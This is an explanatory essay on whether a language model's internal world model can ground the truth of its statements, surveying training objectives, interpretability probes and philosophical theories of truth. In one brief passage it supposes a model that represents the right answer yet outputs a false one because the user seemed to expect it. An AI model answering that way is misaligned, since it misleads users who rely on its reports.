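# Whether a language model's internal world model can ground the truth of what it says

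## What it could mean to ground the truth of a model's statement

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models. These are neural networks, programs with billions of adjustable numbers, that have learned from an enormous amount of text how text tends to continue. People ask them questions about the world and treat the answers as true or false, as they would an encyclopedia entry. Many of the answers are true, but philosophers and AI researchers disagree about why. The network may have formed a world model, roughly an internal representation of how some part of the world is arranged, and its answers may come from there. Or it may simply reproduce what is common in the text it learned from, where true sentences are common.

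### Learning to predict text

Given a stretch of text, a language model assigns a probability to every word that could come next. (Strictly, it works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, but the difference doesn't matter here.) To generate text, a program picks a word using those probabilities, adds it to the end, and runs the model again. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the rule by which the model learns. At each position in the training text, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the average loss.

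A small invented example shows what this rule rewards. Suppose the words "The capital of Australia is" occur 100 times in the training text, followed 70 times by "Canberra" and 30 times by "Sydney", and nothing else in the context distinguishes the two groups. A model that gives Canberra a probability of 0.7 and Sydney 0.3 has an average loss of

−(0.7 × ln 0.7 + 0.3 × ln 0.3) ≈ 0.61.

Canberra is in fact the capital, so a model that gives it 0.99 and Sydney 0.01 looks better informed. Its average loss is

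−(0.7 × ln 0.99 + 0.3 × ln 0.01) ≈ 1.39.

The better-informed model does more than twice as badly, and training would push it back towards 0.7. If the counts were reversed, training would favour Sydney, even though the capital would still be Canberra. In real text, the context often helps, because a model can make different predictions for an answer key and a tourist's forum post. But it is still trained to predict the text. More generally, Wagner and Abend (2025) argue in *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?* that a model's word probabilities match the probabilities of events only if the training data consist solely of faithful reports of those events. They cite a finding that language models lean towards describing bananas as green, presumably because people who write about yellow bananas seldom mention the colour.

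How truthful the output is also depends on how the program picks words. If it draws them in proportion to their probabilities, the model in the example outputs "Sydney" three times in ten. If it always takes the most likely word, it outputs "Canberra" every time. A setting called the temperature sharpens or flattens the probabilities. At a temperature of 0.5, the split of 70 to 30 becomes about 84 to 16. A user would then see a more truthful system, even though the network itself hadn't changed.

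The training described so far is pretraining, the long first stage on text from the web, books and code. It produces what Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, call a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers then turn the base model into a usable assistant through post-training. They train it on examples of good responses, then on human rankings of rival answers or on results that a program can check. Millière and Buckner's earlier survey, *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), says that pretraining gives a model no intrinsic preference for truthful language, while post-training can reduce untruthful output, to a degree that depends heavily on the quality of the human comparisons. For example, raters who think Sydney is Australia's capital will reward a model for saying so.

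### Four meanings of "grounding"

*The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) distinguishes five uses of the word "grounding" in this field: a representation may be linked to the thing it stands for, to perception and movement, to other words, to the common ground between two speakers, or to entries in a database. The paper focuses on the first link, which descends from the older "symbol grounding problem" of how a machine's symbols could mean anything, and it expressly makes no claim that models have any conception of truth or falsity. Grounding the *truth* of a statement is a different matter, and people use that description for at least four things without distinguishing them. The output "Canberra is the capital of Australia" can illustrate all four.

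Grounding the truth of a sentence could mean *making it true*. The sentence "Canberra is the capital of Australia" is true because of a law and what followed from it. In section 3 of the Commonwealth of Australia's *Seat of Government Act 1908*, Parliament determined that the seat of government "shall be in the district of Yass-Canberra". Canberra would still be the capital if every language model were deleted, or if they all represented Sydney as the capital. A world model can make a sentence true in this sense only if the sentence is about the model itself, such as "this network has an internal state that stands for Canberra". Anyone who claims that a world model makes ordinary statements true is mistaken, and the serious debate is about the other senses of grounding.

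The question might instead be what gives the sentence a *truth condition*, a way the world must be for the sentence to be true. False sentences such as "Sydney is the capital of Australia" also have truth conditions, but the world does not meet them. An internal state that ties the word "Canberra" to the city might help give a sentence its truth condition, but this does not make the sentence more likely to be true.

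A statement can also be true by accident. Someone who answers "Canberra" to every question about capital cities will be right about Australia, but no one should rely on them. The usual test is whether the source tracks the fact, meaning that its statement would have been different had the fact been different. Canberra was not the only candidate for Australia's capital. According to the Parliamentary Education Office's *Seat of Government Act 1908*, the search took in more than 60 sites, and in 1904 Parliament settled on Dalgety, in the Snowy Mountains, before changing its mind. The person with one answer would have said "Canberra" even if Parliament had kept Dalgety.

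Finally, a person might want to know which states inside the network *caused* the model to produce the sentence. This is a question about mechanism, and it has an answer for every output, including false ones. It matters here because an accurate internal state doesn't help the reader of a statement if something else produced the statement.

### The argument

Together, the last three senses yield an argument that many people find attractive, and the rest of the debate can be read as a test of it.

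1. The model's sentences have truth conditions.
2. The model has internal states that represent the world.
3. Those states are accurate because of how the world is, and not only because texts agree.
4. The model's statements follow from those states.

Therefore the model's true statements are true for a better reason than that they sound likely. ("True for a better reason" has to mean "true less accidentally". The capital's being Canberra is what makes the sentence true in either case.)

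The fact that any English speaker can read a model's sentences does not establish that they have truth conditions, because readers can find meaning where nobody put any. If waves washed pebbles into the shape of the words "Canberra is the capital of Australia", a passer-by could read them, but nobody would have asserted anything. In *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, Rhee (2026) defends a modest kind of reference for language models but agrees with the sceptics that fluency alone does not settle whether there is meaning or reference.

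The claim about representation depends on how a model produces a correct answer. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) contrasts stating a fact as a high-probability string with stating it from an internal model that links one concept to another. A network with only the string could finish the sentence about Australia's capital, but one with the link should also correctly answer where the federal parliament meets and which city a new ambassador to Australia would move to, even when the wording is new to it.

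Accuracy "because of how the world is" matters most of the four and is the hardest to pin down. There is certainly a causal path from world to model. Rhee traces it from things and events to what people do, then to their language, the training data and finally the network. In a later post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière write that text "bears the world's imprint". If Parliament had stuck with Dalgety as the capital, Australians would have spent a century writing "Dalgety", and a model trained on their writing would output "Dalgety". In that sense, the model's output tracks the fact. Most people outside Australia also know about Canberra in this indirect way, since few of them have read the Act.

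The problem arises when the writers of the training texts are wrong. *Are language models rational?* (2024) gives the sharpest version of this objection. It argues that a model's internal states are correct to the extent that they help it model the training data, so their standard of correctness is tied to the data and only indirectly to the world. The objection holds even if the network builds a world model, because the most efficient one for predicting text might be simpler than reality and inaccurate. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that post-training changes the standard. When developers select internal states because they help produce accurate answers, success depends on how things are. This reply works when someone checks the answers against the world, but if the rater shares the writers' mistake, post-training does nothing new to move the model away from what the texts say.

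For a model's internal states to ground the truth of its statements, the statements must follow from those states. A network might represent Canberra as the capital of Australia and still output "Sydney" because the user seemed to expect it, or because the prompt set up a story in which a character gets it wrong.

All four premises might also hold for a model on one subject, such as capital cities, but not on another, such as drug doses. It therefore probably makes more sense to apply the argument to one subject at a time than to seek a general verdict on language models.

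### "It only predicts the next word"

Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the most common quick objection to the argument, that a language model cannot represent anything because it only predicts the next word. They find two mistakes in this inference. It ignores post-training, which optimises the network for things other than predicting text, and it treats the objective that shaped a system as a complete description of what the system does. In their 2024 survey they had compared it to arguing that a piano cannot produce harmony because it is a collection of hammers striking strings, or that a brain cannot think because it is a collection of firing neurons. The low-level description is correct in each case, but ruling out the high-level one would take a further argument that nothing can fit both descriptions.

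Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, ask why someone who reduces a language model to a word predictor should stop there, since the network multiplies arrays of numbers and could also be called a mere number cruncher. They answer that training a thing towards a goal gives it a function. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy once its makers started to improve it as a toy. Many people use WD-40 as a lubricant, but it is still a water displacer because its makers never reworked it for that purpose. In the same way, pretraining turns a number cruncher into a word predictor, and post-training turns the word predictor into a question answerer.

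This seems right, but it is not enough to ground truth. One of the goals they mention is answering questions to the user's satisfaction, and a user can be satisfied with a false answer.

The slogan does little to undermine the four premises. Whether the sentences have truth conditions depends on what meaning requires. Whether the network represents anything, and whether its statements come from what it represents, depend on what the network learned in training, which the training objective does not determine. For example, a network could complete "The square root of 4 is", one of Jurafsky and Martin's examples, from memory or by doing arithmetic. The slogan does give some reason to doubt the claim about accuracy, because the loss calculation above shows that pretraining rewards agreement with texts even where they are wrong. But it does not prove that claim false, since much of what people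 write is true, and a network may predict that text best by representing what the text is about.

### Why right answers are not enough

Fluent, correct answers don't settle the matter in the argument's favour either. Psychologists distinguish performance, what a subject does on a task, from competence, the underlying ability, and Millière and Buckner warn that language models can be right for the wrong reasons. The test questions may have been in the training text, or some shallow regularity may happen to go with the right answer. (The converse holds too: a model can fail a test for reasons unrelated to the ability in question.)

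*Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) includes a sample from a very small model, with half a billion parameters and some extra training. The generated text correctly gives Canberra as the capital of Australia, then continues just as smoothly, describing it as the country's largest city, on the northern coast, with over 3 million people. Canberra is an inland city in the south-east with roughly half a million people. We can't infer from one sample of a tiny model how often large ones do this, but the sample does show how little the true first sentence revealed about what produced it. The false sentences don't prove that the network's internal picture was wrong either, since the words might not have come from that picture, and we can't tell from the output alone whether they did.

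Researchers therefore examine the model's activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer computes as the network processes text. These are the "internal states" in the argument. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read some feature from the activations. Millière and Buckner illustrate it with grammar. To continue "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" and not "is", a model needs to detect that the subject is plural, despite the singular noun nearby. Researchers train a probe to predict singular or plural from the activations, then test it on sentences it has not seen. High accuracy shows that the activations contain this information, but not that the model uses it.

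An intervention tests whether a model uses the information encoded in its activations. Researchers change the activations and check whether the output changes to match. When they erased information about grammatical number, models got worse at choosing the verb. In the Canberra example, researchers could alter whatever state seems to encode Australia's capital and see whether the model's answers about parliament and the ambassador also change.

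The best-known intervention shows that the method can reveal which internal state caused a statement, but not whether the statement is true. Beckmann and Queloz recount that researchers at Anthropic found a pattern of activation in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge across languages and in images. When the researchers forced this pattern to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it falsely answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

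## What it is for a statement to be true

When Claude 3 Sonnet answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge, the researchers knew which activations had caused the answer because they had set them. But the answer was false because Claude is not a bridge, and nobody needed to know about the activations to see that. The same words would be true on a plaque attached to the bridge, even though a plaque has no understanding.

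### What can be true or false

The same words can be true in one place and false in another, so philosophers ask what kind of thing is true or false. It could be a sentence, the proposition a sentence expresses, or a belief. "Snow is white" and the German "Schnee ist weiß" are two sentences that express one proposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Correspondence Theory of Truth* describes a problem with choosing beliefs. Someone can believe that if whales are fish, then some fish are mammals, without believing that whales are fish. Whether the whole belief is true depends on its parts, so the parts must be true or false even if nobody believes them.

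So a statement can be true even if its source doesn't believe it. But it does need a meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truth* (2006) points out that all the usual candidates for things that can be true are meaningful. A statement here is a meaningful sentence used on a particular occasion, so that words like "I" and "now" refer to something definite. We can suppose for now that a language model's output has meaning in this sense, though whether it does is a separate question.

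### Tarski's schema

In 1935 the logician Alfred Tarski proposed a test for any definition of truth. For each sentence of the language in question, the definition must imply a line like this one:

"Snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white.

The quoted words on the left of the line name a sentence, while the same words on the right are about snow. The line looks empty because the words are repeated, so the difference is easier to see with two languages: "Schnee ist weiß" is true if and only if snow is white.

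Tarski also showed how a definition can pass his test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a toy language with two basic sentences, plus "or" and "not". Four rules define truth for all of it:

1. "Snow is white" is true exactly when snow is white.
2. "Grass is green" is true exactly when grass is green.
3. "A or B" is true exactly when at least one of "A" and "B" is true.
4. "Not A" is true exactly when "A" is not true.

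By rule 3, "Not (snow is white) or grass is green" is true if either half is true. The first half is false by rules 1 and 4, since snow is white. The second half is true by rule 2, so the whole sentence is true. The four rules cover all of the language's infinitely many sentences. Tarski could also define truth for the basic sentences in terms of their parts. "Snow" refers to snow, and a thing satisfies "is white" if and only if it is white. A basic sentence is true if and only if the thing its subject refers to satisfies its predicate.

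The right-hand side of the schema mentions only snow and whiteness, not who produced the sentence or how. Suppose one person reads a thermometer and says that it is four degrees below zero outside, another guesses the same number, and a program picks it at random. If it is four below, all three statements are true. A statement's origin affects whether it is true only when the statement is about that origin, as in "A computer wrote this sentence".

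Philosophers of every school can accept the schema, but they disagree about what to add to it. Hilary Putnam thought Tarski's theory failed completely as an explanation of what truth is. Others think the schema is nearly all there is to say about truth.

### Correspondence to facts

The most familiar addition is that a true statement fits the facts. Bertrand Russell wrote in 1912 that "a belief is true when there is a corresponding fact", and false when there is none. On the usual view, a fact has parts, such as a cat and the property of being on the mat. A statement corresponds to a fact when its parts stand for the fact's parts and fit together in the same way.

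The main argument for this correspondence theory is that it seems obvious. Descartes and Kant took it for granted, and even William James, who offered a rival account, accepted that truth means agreement with reality. In a 2009 survey of philosophers at 99 leading departments, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, 50.8% accepted or leaned towards correspondence, against 24.8% for deflationary theories and 6.9% for theories that tie truth to what people can know or justify. Obviousness alone is weak support, because a rival theory may also be able to explain why correspondence seems obvious. A better argument is that the theory easily explains error. Everyone in the house can have good reasons to believe that the cat is on the mat and still be wrong, because the cat is in the garden.

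It is hard to say what a fact is. Rasmussen (2018), in *Truth, correspondence theory of*, gives the example that there are no hobbits, which is true, though it is unclear what it corresponds to. Russell felt he had to accept negative facts. David Armstrong preferred a single "totality fact", that the positive facts are all the facts there are. W. V. O. Quine suspected that facts were an invention of philosophers, "projected from true sentences for the sake of correspondence".

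Donald Davidson argued that if true sentences correspond to facts, they all correspond to the same one. Suppose a sentence corresponds to the fact that snow is white. "Snow is white" is logically equivalent to the contrived identity "the x such that x is Diogenes and snow is white is the x such that x is Diogenes", because the first description would pick out nothing if snow were not white. Now replace "snow is white" with "grass is green" inside that description. The description still picks out Diogenes, so Davidson assumed that the sentence still corresponds to the same fact. But the new identity is logically equivalent to "grass is green", so the sentence also corresponds to the fact that grass is green and, by the same steps, to every other fact. Critics reject both substitutions, arguing that logically equivalent sentences may state different facts and that descriptions don't behave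 like names.

Correspondence theorists can rely on fewer facts in two ways. Russell and Wittgenstein assigned facts only to the simplest sentences and used rules like Tarski's to determine the truth of the rest. In 1972, Hartry Field went further and replaced facts with reference and satisfaction. On his approach, "There are no hobbits" is true because nothing satisfies "is a hobbit", which seems much less mysterious than a negative fact. But the approach still needs an explanation of what makes "snow" refer to snow, because Tarski's rules only state that it does.

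Truthmaker theorists keep the idea that something in the world makes each truth true, but they don't require truthmakers to be facts or each truth to have a single truthmaker of its own. One cat can make it true both that there is a cat and that there is an animal, and any other cat would also make both true. Truthmaking is not usually causal. In the earlier example, the Australian Parliament's Act helped cause Canberra to be the capital, but the truthmaker is Canberra's being the capital.

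Another old objection is that nobody can step outside their own mind to compare thoughts with reality, so if truth were correspondence, nobody could know anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that water is H2O, yet people knew the Nile contained water long before they knew any chemistry. In the same way, a person can know something true without checking for correspondence. A critic might raise the same objection against a language model trained only on text, which can never compare its sentences with the world. The reply works equally well there as far as truth goes, because a sentence can correspond to a fact even if nothing has ever compared the two.

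### Coherence with other beliefs

On the coherence theory, a statement is true if it fits into a certain system of beliefs, and its truth doesn't depend on facts outside that system. Fitting has to mean more than consistency. "Austen owned a cat" and "Austen never owned a cat" might each be consistent with everything a person believes about her, but they can't both be true. Coherence theorists therefore require that the system entail the statement, or that the two help to explain each other. They also have to say whose beliefs count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Coherence Theory of Truth* lists several answers, from the largest consistent set of beliefs that people now hold to the beliefs of an all-knowing being.

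Brand Blanshard gave the best-known argument for the coherence theory of truth in 1939. He argued that we test a belief by seeing whether it coheres with our other beliefs. If truth were correspondence, a perfectly coherent set of beliefs might still fail to match reality, so coherence would not be a test of truth. Since it is one, he concluded that truth must be coherence. Nicholas Rescher pointed out that the argument works only if coherence is an infallible test. A correspondence theorist would expect coherence to be a good test that sometimes fails.

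Russell's objection of 1907 is simpler and has endured. A false proposition can cohere with a suitably chosen set of others. "Jane Austen was hanged for murder" fits a set that includes a trial and a verdict, while "Jane Austen died in her bed" fits a different set. The coherence theorist needs a reason for preferring the second set, and can't say that it matches the facts. Philosophers call this the "Bishop Stubbs objection", after Russell's own example (The Philosophers' Magazine). Defenders reply that they always meant a set that people believe, and nobody believes the one in which Austen was hanged.

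This answers Russell's example, but it makes truth depend on what people happen to believe. Colin McGinn shows why this is odd by adding Tarski's schema. If "Snow falls from the sky" is true just when it coheres with our beliefs, and also just when snow falls from the sky, then snow falls from the sky just when the belief that it does coheres with our other beliefs. Coherence theorists answer that "just when" doesn't mean "because", so they haven't said that beliefs cause snowfall. But they still seem committed to saying that snow would never have fallen if nobody had ever existed, unless the beliefs in question are those of an all-knowing being.

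It isn't clear that anyone ever held the textbook version of the coherence theory. Candlish and Damnjanovic, in *The Coherence Theory of Truth*, trace that version to Russell and doubt that any of the philosophers usually listed as its supporters accepted it. Harold Joachim, for example, whom Russell was attacking, thought only the one complete system was wholly true and any single judgement was true to a degree.

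### The deflationary view

Frank Ramsey thought in 1927 that truth needed no analysis, because to say it is true that Caesar was murdered is only to say that Caesar was murdered. Later deflationists agree that the instances of Tarski's schema, or something close to it, exhaust the notion of truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deflationism About Truth* (1997) illustrates why they see no deeper property to look for with two truths: Caracas is the capital of Venezuela, and the earth revolves around the sun. Political history explains the first and physics explains the second, but on the deflationist view nothing explains both. Truths have no common feature that explains why they are all true, in the way that shared ancestry explains why all mammals are mammals.

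As Ramsey saw, people still need the word "true" to talk about statements they can't list. "Everything Smith says is true" stands in for an endless series: if Smith says that birds are dinosaurs, then birds are dinosaurs; if Smith says that it is raining, then it is raining; and so on. The best argument for deflationism is that it explains how we use the word without appealing to any puzzling relation or negative facts.

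The usual objection to deflationism is that truth explains things. For example, Mary gets to the party because her belief about the address is true. A deflationist can give the same explanation without the word "true" by saying that Mary believes the party is at 1001 Northside Avenue, and the party is at 1001 Northside Avenue. The general claim that people with true beliefs tend to get what they want uses "true" only to shorten an endless list of such cases. Will Gamester objects that this leaves out the difference between succeeding by coincidence and succeeding for a reason. That difference is real, but it probably depends on how Mary got the address, which a deflationist can also discuss.

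A more technical problem is that we can't prove from the instances of the schema that *all* sentences of the form "If p, then p" are true, because a proof uses only finitely many premises. We can prove only that any single one is true, such as "If it is raining, then it is raining". Field, who later became a deflationist, suggested adding rules for reasoning with the schema itself.

Many philosophers explain a sentence's meaning by its truth condition, but a deflationist who does so seems to rely on the substantial notion of truth that deflationism rejects. In *Truth*, Horwich (1998) accepts that minimalism, his version of deflationism, requires a theory of meaning as use.

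### More than one way of being true

Each theory seems to fit some subjects better than others. Correspondence suits statements like "the cat is on the mat", but it is harder to believe in facts about what is funny. Pluralists conclude that "there is more than one way of being true", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pluralist Theories of Truth* (2012) puts it. Crispin Wright, who started the current debate in 1992, suggested that truth in ethics or comedy might be something like superassertibility. A statement is superassertible if we have grounds for it that no further investigation would overturn. A set of platitudes unites the various kinds of truth, for example that a statement can be true without being justified, and that if it is ever true, it always is. Wright's *A Plurality of Pluralisms* (2013) adds that philosophers who looked for an analysis of truth as such were not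 simply confused, and that a plausible pluralism has to respect what they were after.

Arguments that mix subjects cause trouble. Causing needless pain is wrong; kicking the cat causes needless pain; so kicking the cat is wrong. The argument is plainly valid, which means that if its premises are true, so is its conclusion. But if the first premise is true in one way and the second in another, it isn't clear which kind of truth passes to the conclusion. Most pluralists now answer, with Michael Lynch, that truth is a single property which different subjects realise differently, and that valid arguments preserve the single property. This saves the argument, but then the shared property does the work, and one may wonder what the local ones are for. Misak (2026) objects that multiplying kinds of truth is "cumbersome at best, spurious at worst", when the real differences lie in how we aim at truth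 in each area. (Misak writes on the pragmatists, who connected truth with inquiry and experience.)

### Three statements, and a machine that makes them

Compare "The cat is on the mat", "Jane Austen wrote ten sentences on 17 November 1807" and "There is no largest prime number".

The theories nearly always agree about the cat. They differ if the onlookers have mistaken a stuffed toy for a cat and nobody ever finds out. The statement then fits everything that anyone believes, so a coherence theorist who relies on actual beliefs has to count it as true, although it is false according to the other theories.

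The Austen example, from the literature on coherence, divides the theories more sharply. Correspondence theorists and deflationists can say that "Austen wrote ten sentences that day" is true if she did and false otherwise, even if nobody can find out. Pluralists will presumably agree, since writing is a physical event. But no number of sentences fits our present beliefs better than the numbers next to it, so for most coherence theorists no answer is true. They reply that anyone who objects is assuming that a statement can be true even when no beliefs support it. Austen could have counted her sentences that evening, though. If truth depends on what people believe at the time, the answer was true then and stopped being true when everyone forgot it, which contradicts Wright's platitude that truths stay true.

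The theorem that the primes never end is a problem for the correspondence theorist. The fact it states has no location, so the correspondence theorist has to accept that there are mathematical facts or replace them with facts about something else, such as linguistic conventions. The coherence theorist can say that the axioms of arithmetic entail the theorem, and a pluralist may borrow this answer for mathematics. But the answer doesn't cover every case, because Kurt Gödel showed how to construct a sentence of arithmetic that the standard axioms can't prove if they are consistent. The sentence becomes provable when plausible principles about truth are added to the axioms. Stewart Shapiro objects that if truth were as thin a notion as deflationists claim, adding it shouldn't let us prove anything new about numbers. Field replies that "true" is still only used to generalise here.

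Suppose a language model outputs one of these sentences. To call it true, a correspondence theorist needs its words to refer to things and those things to be as described. A deflationist needs to understand the sentence and then look at the mat or check the proof. A pluralist first has to determine what kind of subject the sentence is about. A coherence theorist needs the sentence to fit the chosen body of beliefs, so an invented biography would not count as true just because its parts agree. None of them needs to know how the network arrived at the sentence, unless the sentence's meaning depends on that.

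The choice of theory affects how worrying a model's training looks. Pretraining rewards agreement with what people write. If truth were coherence with what people actually believe, that would come close to rewarding truth, and a mistake that everyone shared would hardly count as a mistake. On the other theories, everyone can be wrong about the same thing, at least for ordinary claims about the world, so pretraining can still reward false statements.

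### Accuracy, justification, sincerity and knowledge

People often call a statement true when they mean that it is accurate. *Accuracy* is closeness to the truth, or how often a source gets things right, and it comes in degrees. A clock that is always two minutes slow is fairly accurate, although it never shows the right time. A stopped clock is exactly right twice a day but useless for telling the time. Similarly, a model that answers 90 out of 100 questions correctly has an accuracy of 90%, but no single answer is 90% true.

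*Justification* is having good grounds. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mary has good evidence that snow is green and says that it is, so she is justified even though she is wrong.

*Sincerity* is saying what one believes. Suppose a man wants to mislead his sister about where the cat is. He thinks it is in the garden but tells her it is on the mat. Meanwhile, the cat has come in and lain down on the mat, so what he told her is true even though he was lying.

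*Knowledge* requires truth and, on the standard account, justification, but the two together are not enough. A woman glances at a normally reliable clock and reads three o'clock. It is three o'clock, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours ago. Her belief is true and justified, but she doesn't know the time, because she would have read three o'clock whatever the time was. Timothy Williamson holds that people should assert only what they know. By that rule, she shouldn't tell anyone that it is three o'clock, even though her statement would be true.

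## What correlation with shared experience is, and how it differs from truth

Suppose the stopped clock hangs in a railway station and shows three o'clock when it is half past four. A hundred passengers have just read it. A traveller without a watch asks several of them for the time, and they all say three o'clock. If the traveller then tells a friend that it is three o'clock, the statement is false, even though it agrees with everything people in the station have seen and said about the time.

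A language model that has learned only from text is in a similar position. Its statements tend to agree with what people have seen and said, because that is what the text records. We can call this agreement "correlation with shared experience", though the phrase isn't an established term in philosophy and needs a definition.

### The definition and its nearest relatives

*Shared experience* is what people commonly observe, report and accept, as far as there is a record of it. For a given set of claims, such as all the claims in a quiz book, a system's statements correlate with shared experience if the system affirms a larger share of the claims that shared experience supports than of those it doesn't. This definition doesn't depend on whether any of the claims are true.

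What people observe, report and accept can differ. Nearly everyone has seen yellow bananas, but few people write about their colour. People also accept many things that nobody has observed, such as that the earth has a hot iron core. To keep the arithmetic simple, the worked example below uses only common belief, meaning what most people in a given population believe.

Philosophers have two established ideas close to this one. One is *intersubjective agreement*, where different people compare their observations and reach the same judgement. The passengers in the station have it, but the traveller's statement only correlates with it, since the traveller never looked at the clock.

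The other is *empirical adequacy*, which Bas van Fraassen made famous in 1980. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism*, a theory is empirically adequate, roughly, if all its claims about observable things and events are true. Van Fraassen argued that science aims only at theories of this kind, and that scientists who accept a theory need not believe its claims about things too small to see. He meant observation with the unaided senses. Someone using a microscope observes an image, which may or may not show a cell. A distant moon counts as observable because we would see it if we were near enough. A theory could therefore be empirically adequate but wrong about cells or electrons.

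Empirical adequacy doesn't guarantee truth, but it requires much more than agreement with shared experience. An empirically adequate theory must be right about all observable events, including those that nobody ever observes. Suppose a tree fell in an uninhabited forest in 1650, and a theory implies that it stood until 1700. The theory may fit every record in existence, but it isn't empirically adequate. Likewise, if the station clock was wrong, a theory that implies it was right isn't empirically adequate, whatever the passengers think.

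### A thousand claims

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 claims, 900 are true. Most people believe 880 of the true claims and 40 of the false ones.

| | True | False | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common belief accepts | 880 | 40 | 920 |
| Common belief rejects | 20 | 60 | 80 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

Common belief is right about 940 claims, the 880 truths it accepts and the 60 falsehoods it rejects, so its accuracy is 94%. A standard measure of correlation for yes-or-no data is the phi coefficient. It is 1 for a perfect match, 0 for no relation and −1 for a perfect mismatch. Here it is

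φ = (880 × 60 − 40 × 20) / √(920 × 80 × 900 × 100) ≈ 0.64.

This is much less impressive than 94%, because most of the claims were true. Someone who accepted all 1,000 would be right 90% of the time without showing any ability to tell true from false.

Suppose a system copies common belief perfectly. Its correlation with common belief is 1.0, but it gets 60 claims wrong, affirming 40 falsehoods and denying 20 truths. A second system is right about all 1,000 claims, but its correlation with common belief is only 0.64, because phi is the same in both directions. A developer who graded the systems by how well they matched common belief would prefer the first, and would have to introduce the same 60 errors into the second to raise its score to 1.0.

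The correlation between common belief and truth also depends on which claims are in the set. It rises to 1 if we leave out the 60 claims that common belief gets wrong, and falls to −1 if we keep only those 60, because common belief accepts the false ones and rejects the true ones. The correlation is a property of the whole set and comes in degrees, but each claim is true or false regardless of which others are included.

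The table is still useful to a user who asks a single question. Of the 920 claims that the copying system affirms, 880 are true, or about 96%, so a claim it affirms is probably true. But the user can't tell from the table whether a particular affirmed claim is one of the 40 false ones. The system's denials are much less reliable, as a quarter of the claims it denies are true.

### Cases in which they part

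The difference is plainest when everyone shares an error. In the late nineteenth century, physicists generally believed that light waves travel through an invisible medium that fills space, the luminiferous aether, as sound travels through air. This was reasonable, because light behaves like a wave and every other known wave needed a medium. A system that copied the physics books of 1880 would have affirmed that the aether exists, and experts would have agreed, though the claim was already false. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for signs of the earth's motion through the aether and found none. After Einstein published special relativity in 1905, physicists gradually gave up the idea.

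The physicists' observations still hold, and anyone can produce the interference patterns they reported, but the explanation they had accepted was wrong. Van Fraassen used cases like this to argue that a theory's power to explain does not prove that it is true. He pointed out that Huygens explained the diffraction of light and Lorentz explained why moving clocks run slow, yet nobody now thinks either theory is true.

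Shared experience may also contain no answer to a question, such as how many sentences Jane Austen wrote on 17 November 1807. There is no record or common belief for a system's answer to match. Charles Sanders Peirce, the founder of pragmatism, called such facts "buried secrets".

A harder case is when rival theories fit all the evidence, which philosophers call underdetermination. The standard example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* takes from van Fraassen, is Newton's physics. Newton believed that the universe as a whole is at rest, but his laws predict the same observations if it is drifting at a constant speed in some direction. If, as Newton thought, there is a fact about whether it is at rest or drifting, no amount of shared experience will reveal it.

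The philosopher Kyle Stanford doubts that this example shows much, because the rivals differ only in a claim for which Newton's own theory implies we could have no evidence. He thinks a sensible Newtonian would drop that claim and keep the rest. Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin argue that what counts as observable changes as instruments improve, so two theories that look equivalent today may not stay equivalent. They also argue that theories with the same observable consequences can have different amounts of support, for example when a broader, well-tested theory implies only one of them. Most philosophers of science don't accept that every theory has a rival that no observation could ever rule out.

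Stanford thinks the more serious threat comes from theories nobody has thought of yet. The evidence for Aristotle's mechanics also supported Descartes's, the evidence for Descartes's also supported Newton's, and the pattern continued in the twentieth century. Each time, nobody had yet thought of the later theory. Stanford concedes that this history is fallible evidence about the present, but it is hard to see why our generation would be the first to have thought of every serious alternative. The physicist Pierre Duhem made a similar point in 1914. He argued that showing light is not a swarm of projectiles doesn't prove it is a wave in a medium, unless light is "forbidden to be anything else at all."

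Worrall (2009), in *Underdetermination, realism and empirical equivalence*, distinguishes theories that fit the same data so far from theories that share all their observable consequences. Newton's resting and drifting universes are an example of the second kind. The best-known example of the first kind comes from Nelson Goodman, who invented the word "grue" in the 1950s. A thing is grue if someone examines it before the year 2100 and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far was green, and therefore also grue, so "All emeralds are green" and "All emeralds are grue" fit the record equally well. But the first claim implies that the emeralds nobody examines before 2100 are green, and the second implies that they are blue, so at least one of the claims is false.

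Nobody expects blue emeralds, and Worrall denies that a rival hypothesis has equal support merely because it fits the data. But it is hard to say what the extra support consists of. It can't be that the definition of "grue" mentions a date, because someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would have to mention a date to define "green". Goodman's own answer was that "green" is better entrenched, because people have used it, and not "grue", in many successful predictions. That explains our preference by our habits, but it doesn't explain why predictions that follow those habits should keep coming true.

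The brain in a vat is the most extreme case. A scientist keeps a brain alive in a tank, and a computer feeds it the signals it would have received from a body. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Brain in a Vat Argument* sets out the sceptic's argument as follows. If I know some ordinary fact, such as that I have hands, I know that I am not a brain in a vat. I don't know that I am not one. So I don't know the ordinary fact. The second premise looks plausible because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Brains in a Vat* notes, experience in the vat would be just as it actually is. If one computer fed signals to the whole human race, as in the film *The Matrix*, people would agree that there is a tree in the square, and could describe it to one another and seem to sit under it together, even though no tree existed.

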